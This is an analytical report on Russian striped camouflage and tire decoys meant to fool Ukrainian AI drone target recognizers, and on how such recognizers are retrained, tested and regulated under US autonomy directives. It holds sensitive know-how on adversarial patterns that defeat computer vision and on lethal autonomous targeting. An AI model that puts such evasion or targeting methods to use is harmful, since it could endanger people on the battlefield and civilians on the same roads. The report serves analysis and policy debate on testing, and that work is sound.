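With these values, the paint doesn't help against a drone whose operator watches constantly, but it halves detections when the operator waits for the AI to flag targets. Both camps can therefore be right about different ways of flying. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"* reports that in July *The Economist* still described most combat drones as remotely piloted. That favors the skeptics for most drones, but not necessarily for Hornets, because most Hornet strikes used AI targeting.

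### What the evidence shows so far

Reports through early October 2026 give no measurement of the paint's effect. On June 9, ten days after the first report of a striped truck, the Azov officer said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. But he was speaking of the whole campaign, in which Russia had also hung nets and posted men with shotguns along the roads, and few trucks may have had the new paint by then. Rozouvan's September figure shows that Ukraine kept using AI-guided Hornets on a large scale, so the paint probably hadn't made them useless, though it could still have made them moderately less effective.

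Strike videos can't settle the question either. A video of a burning striped truck shows that the paint does not always work, but a truck that the software overlooks produces no strike video. A fair test would run the same recognizer on striped and plain trucks, filmed on the same roads, from the same height and in the same light, and count how many of each it missed.

Even complete records can leave the effect of paint uncertain. A 1918 British Admiralty analysis, cited by Fast Company, found that submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47 percent of voyages and unpainted ships on 1.12 percent, which suggests that the paint did harm. But among torpedoed ships, 43 percent of the painted ones sank, compared with 54 percent of the unpainted ones. Unlike the Admiralty, which knew how many ships had sailed, Ukraine probably does not know how many striped trucks its drones have flown past.

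### Tires on the wings of bombers

Russia had already tried to keep image recognition from identifying its parked aircraft. Around August 2023, its air force began laying old tires on bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite picture from August 28 shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. *The War Zone* suggested at the time that the tires were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored picture of the target. Russia also gave its warships in Crimea shading that broke up their outlines.

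Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said at a public discussion of AI in Washington in September 2024 that such tires confuse many computer vision models. Her remark does not confirm what the Russians intended, although Newdick treats it as if it does. She spoke of computer vision models in general, did not say which ones anyone had tested, and did not mention a missile that had missed because of tires.

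The aircraft case also favors the deceiver more than the truck case does, because a missile that finds its target by itself in the last seconds has no operator to notice the tires. However, the attacker knows where the air base is and can photograph the plane again before the next strike. Moore's wider worry, as Newdick relays it, was that programmers could spend inordinate time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appears.

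### How Ukraine collects and uses new examples

Ukraine has plenty of video from the front. Its defense ministry reports more than 50,000 drone video streams a month, according to *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, an October 2026 article on the government-backed news site UNITED24 Media. Antoniuk reported earlier in 2026 that the ministry claimed more than 100,000 analyzed feeds, twice as many, and neither report explains the difference. VPK.name puts the front-line video from 2024 at 228 years, or about two million hours.

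Humphreys thought retraining would need thousands of images. A drone can film 3,000 frames of one striped truck in two minutes at 25 frames a second, but they would all show the same paint job and stretch of road. The MSTAR radar collection has the same weakness, with many images of few vehicles. Developers need footage of different trucks, patterns, seasons and viewing angles, and they have to wait for drones to film it. People must also find and label the striped trucks in the video, and the existing recognizer helps least with those trucks. Newdick notes that developers can also train in a digital environment, which could supply some of the missing variety.

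Ukraine has built several institutions to shorten this work. Brave1 Dataroom, the shared platform for training and checking models, opened in 2026. In March 2026, Britain announced £500,000 to help set up the A1 defense AI center at Ukraine's defense ministry. According to VPK.name, the center is supposed to reduce the time it takes to use new front-line data to update a particular drone's software. The site doesn't report how quickly the center has done this, and its account needs some caution because it is a Russian retelling.

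An improved recognizer may be easier to distribute to some drones than to others. CSIS describes Ukrainian recognition software sold in separate modules, each consisting of a small chip that holds the software and sometimes a camera. Manufacturers can fit the same module to many kinds of drone, so one improved recognizer can work on all of them. Perennial Autonomy, however, developed the Hornet's targeting system itself. Ukrainian units modify the drone's engine and radio, but changing the recognizer requires access to the model and preferably to its training data. The public record does not show whether Ukrainian teams have that access or must send their pictures to the company and wait for a new version.

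Foreign developers also receive Ukrainian footage. In *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, Hale (2026) reports that the US company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of it to train AI for drones, and Ukraine has agreed to give Britain access to battlefield data. Sharing brings in more people to label video and build models, but it speeds up Ukraine's own updates only if Ukrainian drones get the improved models.

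Nobody has published how long Ukraine needs to update its drones' AI to recognize the striped trucks. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage, but he would not discuss specifics. He told *The Economist* that Ukraine adapts faster than Russia. The closest documented figure from the war is for the acoustic network Zvook, which needs about a week to record a new type of drone. The Azov officer said that drones become obsolete very quickly and that everything from navigation to control can change within three months. An update could therefore be useful even if it took several weeks, but half a year would usually be too late.

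In the meantime, crews have to recognize the trucks themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and to retrain the models for new surroundings. Crews facing striped trucks can watch the live video instead of waiting for the software to flag something, but each operator can then fly fewer drones. They can also use a thermal camera if the drone has one. Developers can lower the software's confidence threshold without retraining it, but that produces more false alarms, each of which the operator has to reject. Suppose a road carries 1,000 vehicles, 950 of them civilian. If the lower threshold raises the share of civilian vehicles that the software flags from 1 to 5 percent, the number of false alarms rises from about 10 to about 48.

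### Testing before release

Civilians also use the supply roads, so a retrained recognizer that flags too many vehicles can be worse than one that misses trucks. De Cubber gave the example of software that learns to find military buses, which its developers would not want to generalize to school buses. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

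Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The camouflage would then help drones find the trucks. But a recognizer that relies on the stripes has learned little about trucks, just as some radar recognizers relied on the grass around a tank. It would fail when crews repainted their trucks, and it could respond to other striped objects. The test set should therefore contain striped military trucks, civilian vehicles with bold markings, and plain military trucks to check that the recognizer can still identify them.

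Little is known about the tests Ukraine requires, except that the defense ministry's Avengers team keeps separate test pictures. Manufacturers can take new equipment to the Iron Range, a proving ground that received nearly 750 applications and ran more than 550 tests in its first year. UNITED24 Media doesn't report how many of those tests involved recognition software, or whether an updated model has to be retested. The ministry has not published a minimum accuracy or a maximum false-alarm rate that a model must meet before release.

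The ministry's best-known performance figure, that the Avengers software identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment, also dates from before Russia repainted the trucks. The ministry had already reported it in 2025, along with a time of 2.2 seconds to detect an object. A new figure for striped trucks would show whether an update had worked, but Russia could also use it to decide which patterns to keep.

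### Patterns computed to fool a particular model

People can paint a truck to look unfamiliar without knowing how the recognizer works. An adversarial attack, by contrast, uses a pattern calculated from a neural network, either the opponent's own or a substitute, to cause errors. Fast Company cites research on such attacks to explain why the stripes might work, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that anyone computed the truck paint pattern, which Newdick calls improvised.

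Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested computed patterns in two ways. In the first test, they altered small digital pictures of everyday objects. The network classified 73 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows how its accuracy fell, depending on what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
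| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model still did most of the damage. But this attacker could change every pixel in the image, which someone altering a real truck cannot do.

In the second test, held outdoors, the team put printed patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (120 meters). They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three recognizers. When they added the patterns to the video digitally, detection fell to almost zero. The printed patterns also interfered with the software at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 meters), where the camera could no longer capture them clearly. The team estimated that at the much greater distances of a realistic surveillance mission, the patterns would have to be at least as large as football fields. They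 concluded that the method was suitable only for objects that rarely move and was infeasible for a vehicle's roof or paint.

Video also gives the software many chances to identify a moving vehicle. The team calculated that even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames would let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. The estimate is probably too optimistic for the defender, because successive frames look almost the same. A pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, and its failures may come in clusters.

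These results apply only partly to the striped trucks. Broad stripes remain visible from farther away than a detailed printed pattern, so the 100-foot limit does not apply to them. The recognizers in the outdoor test were also trained on data sets published between 2016 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to current software. The trucks still fit the study's more general conclusion that cheaper methods requiring no computation are often more practical and more effective than adversarial patterns.

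In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The recognizer's score, which combines finding a vehicle and naming it correctly, dropped from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining on images with reflectors raised it to 56 percent, but the team had unlimited labeled examples of exactly the change it wanted to handle. Ukrainian developers have to gather their examples from the war, and the next truck may have a different pattern.

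*Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) covers a wider range of methods, including the use of light, masking and specialized images. They compiled these options from open sources after the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, which answers technical questions for the Pentagon, was asked for ways to defeat an adversary's recognition software. The public summary shows that the Pentagon's community took the problem seriously, but it gives no measured effects, so readers can't tell from it which methods work.

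Zhang and colleagues advise armed forces to protect their training data and the details of their models. Ukraine goes against that advice by sharing footage with more companies and governments. The first experiment suggests that the added risk is limited. An attacker who knew both the data and the design lowered the network's accuracy to 10 percent, compared with 18 percent for an attacker who knew neither. An army whose opponent can easily repaint its trucks probably gains more from faster access to labeled pictures than it loses from that 8-point difference.

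## Laboratory methods for faster retraining and retesting

Before a Ukrainian drone can recognize striped trucks, developers have to label pictures, retrain the model and test the result. Researchers have tried to shorten each of these steps. Draper, a nonprofit US research laboratory, built a recognizer that accepts new targets without retraining. The US Army tried to get labels from what soldiers already do, and the Dutch research institute TNO used AI to search for the kinds of pictures that a recognizer gets wrong. All three methods are experimental, and none of the teams measured how long a full update takes.

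### Draper's recognizer for new targets

Adding one class to a conventional neural network can take days or weeks of retraining, even on powerful computers. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that doesn't need this retraining. Shortly before a mission, the user types a few descriptions of the target, supplies a few example pictures, or does both.

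The system relies on a vision-language model, a network that has learned from a very large number of pictures paired with text. Such a model turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives a picture and its matching text similar embeddings, so the word "truck" ends up close to pictures of trucks. To add a class c, the software combines the embeddings of the descriptions and examples into one embedding, w_c. It then draws boxes around anything in the image that looks like an object and computes an embedding v for each box. In the usual form of this method, the score for class c is

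s_c = (v · w_c) / (‖v‖ ‖w_c‖),

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The box gets the name of the class with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds a threshold. A new class therefore requires one new embedding and no change to the network's parameters.

Written descriptions can also distinguish between similar vehicles. Palladino and colleagues show a picture in which the system picks out two medical trucks from a row of nearly identical ones. In principle, a drone crew could have typed "military truck with black and white stripes" to search for such trucks on the day the first one appeared.

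The team tested the system in a US Navy competition to find unexploded ordnance on airfields. A drone filmed the runways from 8 to 10 meters above. The underlying model had never trained on the six types of ordnance, so the team described them in everyday terms, comparing one bomblet to a silver baseball. The test covered 21 runway layouts with 410 objects.

| Type of ordnance | Objects | Share found and correctly named (recall) | Share of uses of the name that were correct (precision) |
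|---|---|---|---|
| BLU-63 bomblet | 19 | 95% | 90% |
| BLU-26 bomblet | 100 | 78% | 94% |
| PTAB-2.5KO bomblet | 95 | 72% | 69% |
| Rockeye bomblet | 101 | 67% | 69% |
| BLU-97 bomblet | 59 | 59% | 42% |
| 155 mm artillery shell | 36 | 28% | 100% |
| All types (weighted) | 410 | 68% | 75% |

The artillery shell did worst because it has few features that a person can put into words. Its description, a bullet-shaped olive or brown object, also fits other ordnance, so the software often mislabeled shells as bomblets. The BLU-26 was sometimes so close in color to the runway that the software drew no box around it. A better description can't fix that, because the software compares descriptions only with objects it has boxed.

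The team did not run a conventionally trained recognizer on the same images, so it is unclear how much less accurate the flexible method is. As a rough guide, the underlying model scored 27.3 percent on rare classes in a public benchmark, compared with 33.1 percent on all classes. On the airfields, the system missed or misnamed almost a third of the explosives, which is too many for it to clear a runway alone. Potential customers told Draper they saw the system as a complement to recognizers trained on large labeled datasets. It could serve as a stopgap for the first days after an adversary changes its equipment, while developers retrain the main recognizer.

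Adding a description doesn't change the older classes' embeddings, but it can cause the software to mislabel objects that belong to those classes. For example, if an ordinary truck scores 0.31 for "truck" and 0.33 for a newly added "orange road-repair truck", the software will label it a road-repair truck. The system therefore still needs a regression test, and a user who edits a description minutes before takeoff would have to run one on the spot. According to Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, the laboratory is developing a tool that reviews a user's wording and suggests improvements before the mission. Such a tool could catch a vague description, but finding a conflict with older targets would still require a test on pictures of them.

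### Labels from soldiers' ordinary work

A common rule of thumb is that training a detector from scratch takes about 10,000 labeled examples, while extending one already trained on other pictures takes about 1,000. Army researchers called the cycle of collecting, labeling and retraining "unsustainable for chaotic combat environments" in a talk summary published by DSIAC, the Pentagon's information center for defense systems.

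Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*, propose taking labels from tasks that soldiers already perform, which they call opportunistic sensing. They warn that asking soldiers to label data during a fight could distract them, with catastrophic results. But a soldier who marks a vehicle on a map or aims at it has already indicated that something important is in view. Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, describes software that uses motion sensors on a rifle to distinguish six states, including steady aiming, following a moving target and firing. The software identified the state correctly 95 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the soldier was aiming at a real target.

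An Army experiment, probably the one that Hung, Choi and colleagues published in 2021, tested the approach with ten people on a simulated mission. They watched video and marked the frames in which targets of three classes first appeared. These marks are partial labels because they show when a target was visible but not where it was in the picture. In a short review after the mission, they marked the targets' locations in the chosen frames. The researchers then took a detector trained on one class and used the participants' data to retrain it on a new class.

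With eight training images of a target class, the detector scored an AP50 of 85.6 out of 100 on new pictures of that class. AP50 counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Average recall, which usually includes stricter overlap requirements, was only 42.5, so many of the boxes were probably loose. Ten minutes of retraining produced an AP50 of 58.3. The researchers also enlarged the training set 192-fold by adding copies of the pictures with random parts covered, which made the detector better at finding small or partly hidden targets.

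The Army result fits with other work on learning from few examples, although the tasks differ. *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) trained a radar recognizer on a few labeled images per class plus unlabeled ones. It reached 82 percent accuracy with 5 labels per class, 89 percent with 10, 94 percent with 20 and more than 98.5 percent with over 80. These tests used standard operating conditions, so the recognizer did not have to handle modified vehicles. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) tested a detector for small targets in infrared images, which performed nearly as well with 25 training images as with the full set of about 250. The detector learns what the background looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit, so it can find a small target but can't tell a tank from a truck.

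Labeling errors are more serious in a small training set. One wrong label among 8,000 hardly matters, but one among eight is an eighth of the data. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, a study of medical images, distinguishes random errors, which a tired reader might make, from systematic errors, which come from a bias. In a large dataset, random errors partly cancel out, but the recognizer learns systematic errors because they all point the same way.

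A soldier who marks one frame too late makes a random error, but if every soldier overlooks trucks under a new kind of netting, the error is systematic. Nobody labels those trucks, so the recognizer will probably overlook them too. Worse, soldiers may fire at a civilian van that they have mistaken for a military one, and without a check, the software would store the van as an example of a target. The review after the mission is supposed to catch such errors, but in the experiment the same people marked and reviewed the frames. In the field, somebody else should review them, preferably with other evidence of what the vehicle was.

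Boxes can also be in the wrong place. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) imitates careless labeling by randomly shifting and resizing the training boxes by 10, 20 and 30 percent. A box shifted sideways by 30 percent of its width still has an overlap of 0.54 with the correct box. If it is also shifted up by 30 percent of its height, the overlap drops to 0.32, below the 0.5 that AP50 requires. The paper reports that its training method withstands such errors better than the methods it was compared with, so developers can reduce the effect of misplaced boxes without redrawing every one.

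### Forgetting old variants

Retraining a network on eight pictures of a new target can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gets worse at recognizing older equipment. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce L_new(θ), the error on the new pictures. If those are the only pictures used, L_new does not include errors on older equipment, so training does not correct them.

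The most direct remedy is to mix in stored pictures of the older targets and reduce

L_new(θ) + β·L_old(θ),

where β sets how much the older targets count. This requires access to the old training data, which a frontline unit with a purchased drone may not have. Developers can also freeze most of the network and train only its last part. The features for older targets then survive, but the new class has to make do with features that the network learned for other objects.

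A further option needs no old pictures, only two versions of the network. Developers average their parameters:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_0 + λ·θ_1.

*WiSE-OD* (2025) tested such mixtures for infrared object detection.

| Test images | First network only (λ = 0) | Equal mixture (λ = 0.5) | Second network only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| With added random noise | 31.2 | 42.5 | 28.1 |

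The second network was 12 points better on the original images but 3 points worse on the noisy ones. The equal mixture scored higher than both networks on both sets. This is encouraging for updates because averaging takes little computing time. However, the experiment compared image conditions, not old and new versions of a vehicle, so it doesn't show how much worse a recognizer gets at recognizing an unmodified T-72 after training on a modified one. Shaya's radar experiment, in which new pictures of 30 vehicle types made recognition of ten others worse, is closer to that situation. The Army's published scores cover only the new class, so they don't show whether the detector still recognized the first one.

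### Synthetic training images

When real pictures of a variant are scarce, developers can make artificial ones by computing them from a digital model of the vehicle, as in the radar tests with T-72s, or by altering real pictures, as the Army team did when it covered parts of them.

Generative AI offers a more selective method. *Improving Automatic Target Recognition in Low Data Regime using Semi-Supervised Learning* (Khmaissia and Frigui, 2023) used a recognizer's confidence to decide which infrared images to generate, concentrating on the cases where the recognizer was least confident. This targets the recognizer's weaknesses only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If it confidently misidentifies a variant, the method would not generate more images of that variant.

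A related shortage occurs when developers have labeled images from one sensor but none from another. *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation*, by Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao, describes software that translates images from one kind to the other without matched pairs of the same scene, so the existing labels can help train a recognizer for the new sensor.

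Synthetic changes are also useful for testing. In TNO's 2026 study, artificial snow, rain, blur and blocked areas cut a dog-breed classifier's accuracy from 90 to 38 percent. A developer can run such a test in an afternoon instead of waiting for winter. But the test covers only the changes that developers anticipated, and artificial snow may differ from real snow in ways that affect the software's performance. Synthetic images can reduce the number of real pictures of the enemy's latest modification that developers need for training and testing, but they can't replace those pictures entirely.

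### TNO's search for systematic failures

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness in a retrained recognizer, which might be right 90 percent of the time but fail on nearly every vehicle in fog. People usually look for such patterns by sorting through the misclassified pictures by hand. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to speed this up with a five-step method that uses vision-language models.

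1. Run the classifier on labeled test images and record which answers are right.
2. Use a vision-language model to compute an embedding e_x for each image x.
3. Subtract the average embedding e_c of the image's class, leaving e_x − e_c. If e_x is roughly the sum of a part for the vehicle and a part for its surroundings, this removes most of the vehicle and leaves the surroundings.
4. Sort the results into groups of similar images. The software may leave unusual images ungrouped.
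5. Show ten images from each group to a second model, GPT-5 mini, and ask for up to five words that describe what they have in common.

An analyst can then look for groups with low accuracy and read the descriptions for a likely cause.

The team began with dogs because vision-language models were trained on many pictures of them. The classifier identified 93 breeds with 90 percent accuracy on 887 test images. The method formed nine groups of images, such as dogs in snow and dogs on furniture. Accuracy was lowest, at 71 percent, in a group whose description included cluttered backgrounds, low resolution and blur. That group contained only 14 images, about four misclassified, so its low score may be due to chance. The method left 469 images ungrouped. Judging from the published accuracies, these included about half of the classifier's roughly 84 mistakes.

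In the next test, the team damaged every image with one of the five artificial faults. The method sorted the images into three groups. Almost all the images with black bars formed their own group, while snow shared a group with rain, and motion blur shared one with large blacked-out areas. The descriptions mostly fit the faults, though one also included "indoor", which was wrong for many of the images. Because every image was damaged, the method did not have to find a few faulty images among many good ones, which is the harder task testers face.

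The military test used 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier's accuracy was 81 percent on the first video, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third. The method put most of the second video in one group of 57 images, on which the classifier scored 44 percent. This group held about 32 of the classifier's roughly 64 mistakes, as calculated from the published figures. The method therefore located the largest failure, but its description of the group, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", omitted the obvious problem, which was the poor quality of the video. An analyst could have found the same weakness by listing the accuracy for each video.

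Alblas and colleagues do not report how many real failures the method found and missed. Nobody had a complete list of the classifier's weaknesses to check the results against. The team's main score measures how compact and well separated the groups are, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was higher for the Ukrainian vehicles (0.83) than for the undamaged dog pictures (0.67), even though the vehicle groups were less informative. A high score therefore does not prove that the method finds useful patterns.

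The subtraction in step 3 probably works less well for military vehicles because their surroundings vary too little. If every picture of one vehicle type shows snow, the class average includes the snow, and subtracting it removes the condition the analyst wants to find. Alblas and colleagues also suspect that vision-language models know less about military vehicles than about dogs, but could not tell how much each cause contributed. Combining the Ukrainian pictures with two other military collections did not solve the problem. Most of the 22 resulting groups contained pictures from only one collection, and their descriptions repeated terms such as "low resolution" and "small".

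Another weakness is that the team used the same vision-language model to classify the vehicles and to compute the embeddings for the search. If that model misses a difference between two vehicles, the classifier may confuse them and the search may be unable to group the errors. Computing the embeddings with an independent model would be a better check. The search also needs correct labels for the test images. It could not form a group of fewer than five images, so a new variant that appears in only three would never show up as its own group.

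The team concludes that the method is not ready to replace human testers but could help them decide where to look first. That seems right, although the study did not measure how much time analysts would save. To check an updated recognizer, testers could run the search on the old and new versions and examine any group where accuracy fell. They would still need a fixed regression test, because the groups can change between sets of pictures.

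### From public images to combat sensors

Results can vary widely even within one war. In the Ukrainian videos, the same classifier was almost twice as accurate on the third as on the second. Public photographs of military vehicles usually have high resolution and show the vehicle in the center, while a drone may capture it as a small, blurred shape under trees. Vision-language models may also have been trained on the public test pictures, as Alblas and colleagues acknowledge for every dataset except their unpublished one. If so, a good score on those pictures can partly reflect memorization.

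Changing the viewpoint alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five models of the kind that Draper uses on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories and no extra training. The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 27.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 69 percent. Draper's system had an F1 score of 69 percent, but it had to distinguish only six types of object on nearly empty runways. When Tsourveloudis cut the number of possible names from 80 to an average of 3.2, results improved fifteenfold. A crew could therefore list only the vehicles it expects on a given road, but the software might then label an unexpected vehicle as one of those listed.

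Results from ordinary cameras apply least well to radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that a vision-language model can interpret a new kind of data only if developers build and train it for that purpose, and presents a feasibility study of doing so with radar images. Draper lists infrared and radar only as possible additions to its system. A drone unit with daylight cameras could try these methods now on its own footage, but a radar unit would first have to collect and label enough images to adapt the underlying model.

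## US rules on retesting a changed weapon

Good laboratory results are not enough for a US unit to put a retrained recognizer into a weapon. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version called for weapons that work against adaptive adversaries and for new tests after a change. A 2023 revision added that developers must be able to reprogram the software quickly. Neither version sets a minimum accuracy, a number of test images or a deadline, so officials decide in each case how much testing is enough.

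### What the directive requires after a change

The directive's testing rules cover two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and identify the candidates. The rules don't apply to unarmed platforms or other equipment that isn't a weapon, so they probably don't cover the Navy's mine-hunting drones or the radar warning receivers on aircraft.

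The table compares the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with the 2023 version that replaced it.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | Weapons must work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" | Adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that they do | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
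| Software after a change | A regression test, automated where feasible | Tests by the "best-available" methods, automated where feasible |
| Speed of updates | No requirement | Tests must confirm that AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" |
| Monitoring in service | No specific requirement | The owner must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests |
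| New approval for a modified autonomous weapon | No list of changes that require it | Required if the changes differ substantially from what officials approved |

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", because no test can guarantee that a weapon will handle every countermeasure. But someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The 2023 testing section no longer uses the term "regression test", but testers must still show that a change has not degraded "critical safety features". The new wording gives officials more discretion, because it calls for "appropriate" tests and refers to the direction of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Another paragraph makes the military departments responsible for testing any change after a weapon's first operational test, so it is hard to defend reading the section as requiring new tests only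 if DOT&E asks for them.

The directive does not define "critical safety feature." A recognizer's ability to avoid identifying school buses as targets presumably counts as one. Its ability to recognize an older tank may not, because missing a tank makes the weapon less useful without endangering anyone the operator wants to spare. An update that left the recognizer no longer able to recognize the T-72 could therefore pass the safety test. Testing against the general requirement that weapons work as anticipated should reveal this problem, but only if the testers include old tanks.

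Both versions also call for extra tests when a change creates a new "operating state", the directive's term for the system's status. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. This rule suits conventional software, where a new function often adds a state or a new path between states. Retraining usually adds neither, but it can change which objects the drone recognizes as trucks and therefore starts tracking. A tester who looked only for new states could miss that change.

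The requirement for rapid reprogramming applies to the update process, not to any single update. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, three senior officials must verify that tests have shown developers can correct unintended behavior quickly enough. The directive does not specify a number of days. A demonstration could also be too easy if the developers already have thousands of labeled images of the new target, because it would measure only retraining time and omit the time a real unit would need to find and label those images.

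Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves. Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the military department would still have to test the weapon, but the senior officials would not have to check that it had.

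### The revision ordered in June 2026 and the Senate's proposals

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. President Trump issued the memorandum on June 5, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the deadline was September 3. News coverage through early December 2026 shows no sign of a new version, so the 2023 rules are probably still in force, but the department may have finished the revision without announcing it. In April, it revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets without public disclosure, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

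The revision has not been published, so nobody outside the government can tell what it changes. The memorandum gives only the revision's general direction. It orders faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also rigorous testing of AI systems. Officials could cite these orders either to shorten retesting or to defend it. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would cover recognizing a truck with unfamiliar paint.

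The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor would therefore need permission to remotely update a drone's recognizer in a way that changes its behavior. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI and for keeping it reliable in service. If those methods specify how many trials an update needs, they could affect retesting more than the directive does.

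People disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means, which complicates the revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, therefore calls for an updated definition. The definition determines which weapons need senior review after a substantial change, so narrowing it would exempt more updates from that review even if the testing rules stayed the same.

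Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved a set in the summer of 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They do not bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass the same text and, normally, the president signs it. Such rules usually form part of the annual defense authorization bill, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that lawmakers had not settled that bill in early December. The Senate's proposals on review and verification therefore appear to have had no legal force by then, and negotiators could still change or drop them.

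### How many trials a retest needs

Suppose a recognizer names a repainted truck correctly with probability p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets all n trials right is p^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that p is at least some required value p₀ need enough trials that a recognizer below p₀ would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

p₀^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p₀).

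For p₀ = 0.9, the formula gives 28.4, so the testers need 29 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number considerably.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Just after an adversary repaints its trucks, developers may have only a few pictures of them. If the recognizer gets all n test pictures right, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is 69 percent for eight pictures and 86 percent for 20. The Army's experimental detector learned a new class from eight training images. By this measure, showing that it is 90 percent reliable would take at least 29 separate test images, all recognized correctly.

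A strict test also rejects many good recognizers. One that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of getting 29 out of 29, though it exceeds the 90 percent requirement. The developers may then spend another week retraining a recognizer that was already good enough. If they instead keep retesting it until it gets a perfect score, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds, because even a poor recognizer will eventually pass.

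The trials also have to be independent, and pictures from the same video usually aren't. Testers can make a rough correction for this. If they have n pictures, m of each truck, and the results for pictures of the same truck have a correlation ρ, the pictures are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Take 300 video frames of three striped trucks, 100 frames per truck, with an invented correlation of 0.5. They are worth about six trials. A perfect score on all 300 frames would then support a claim of about 61 percent reliability, although a tester who treated them as independent would report more than 99 percent.

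Test images for false alarms are easier to get, because pictures of civilian vehicles are plentiful. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software flags fewer than one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 different vehicles with none flagged. They can collect these before the adversary changes anything and run them through each new recognizer in minutes. They can do the same with older military vehicles. The need for speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the regression test, since most of the work is done before a new variant appears.

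But testers can't demand a perfect score on every older vehicle. A recognizer that is right 99.9 percent of the time would still fail a 299-trial test about one time in four, and it would have almost no chance of passing 50 such tests, one for each of 50 vehicle types. Comparing the old and new versions on the same pictures is more practical. Suppose the old version gets 9,600 of 10,000 pictures right and the new one gets 9,620. The new version may have fixed 120 errors and made 100 new ones. If 90 of the new errors involve the same type of bus, the testers should reject the update despite its higher score.

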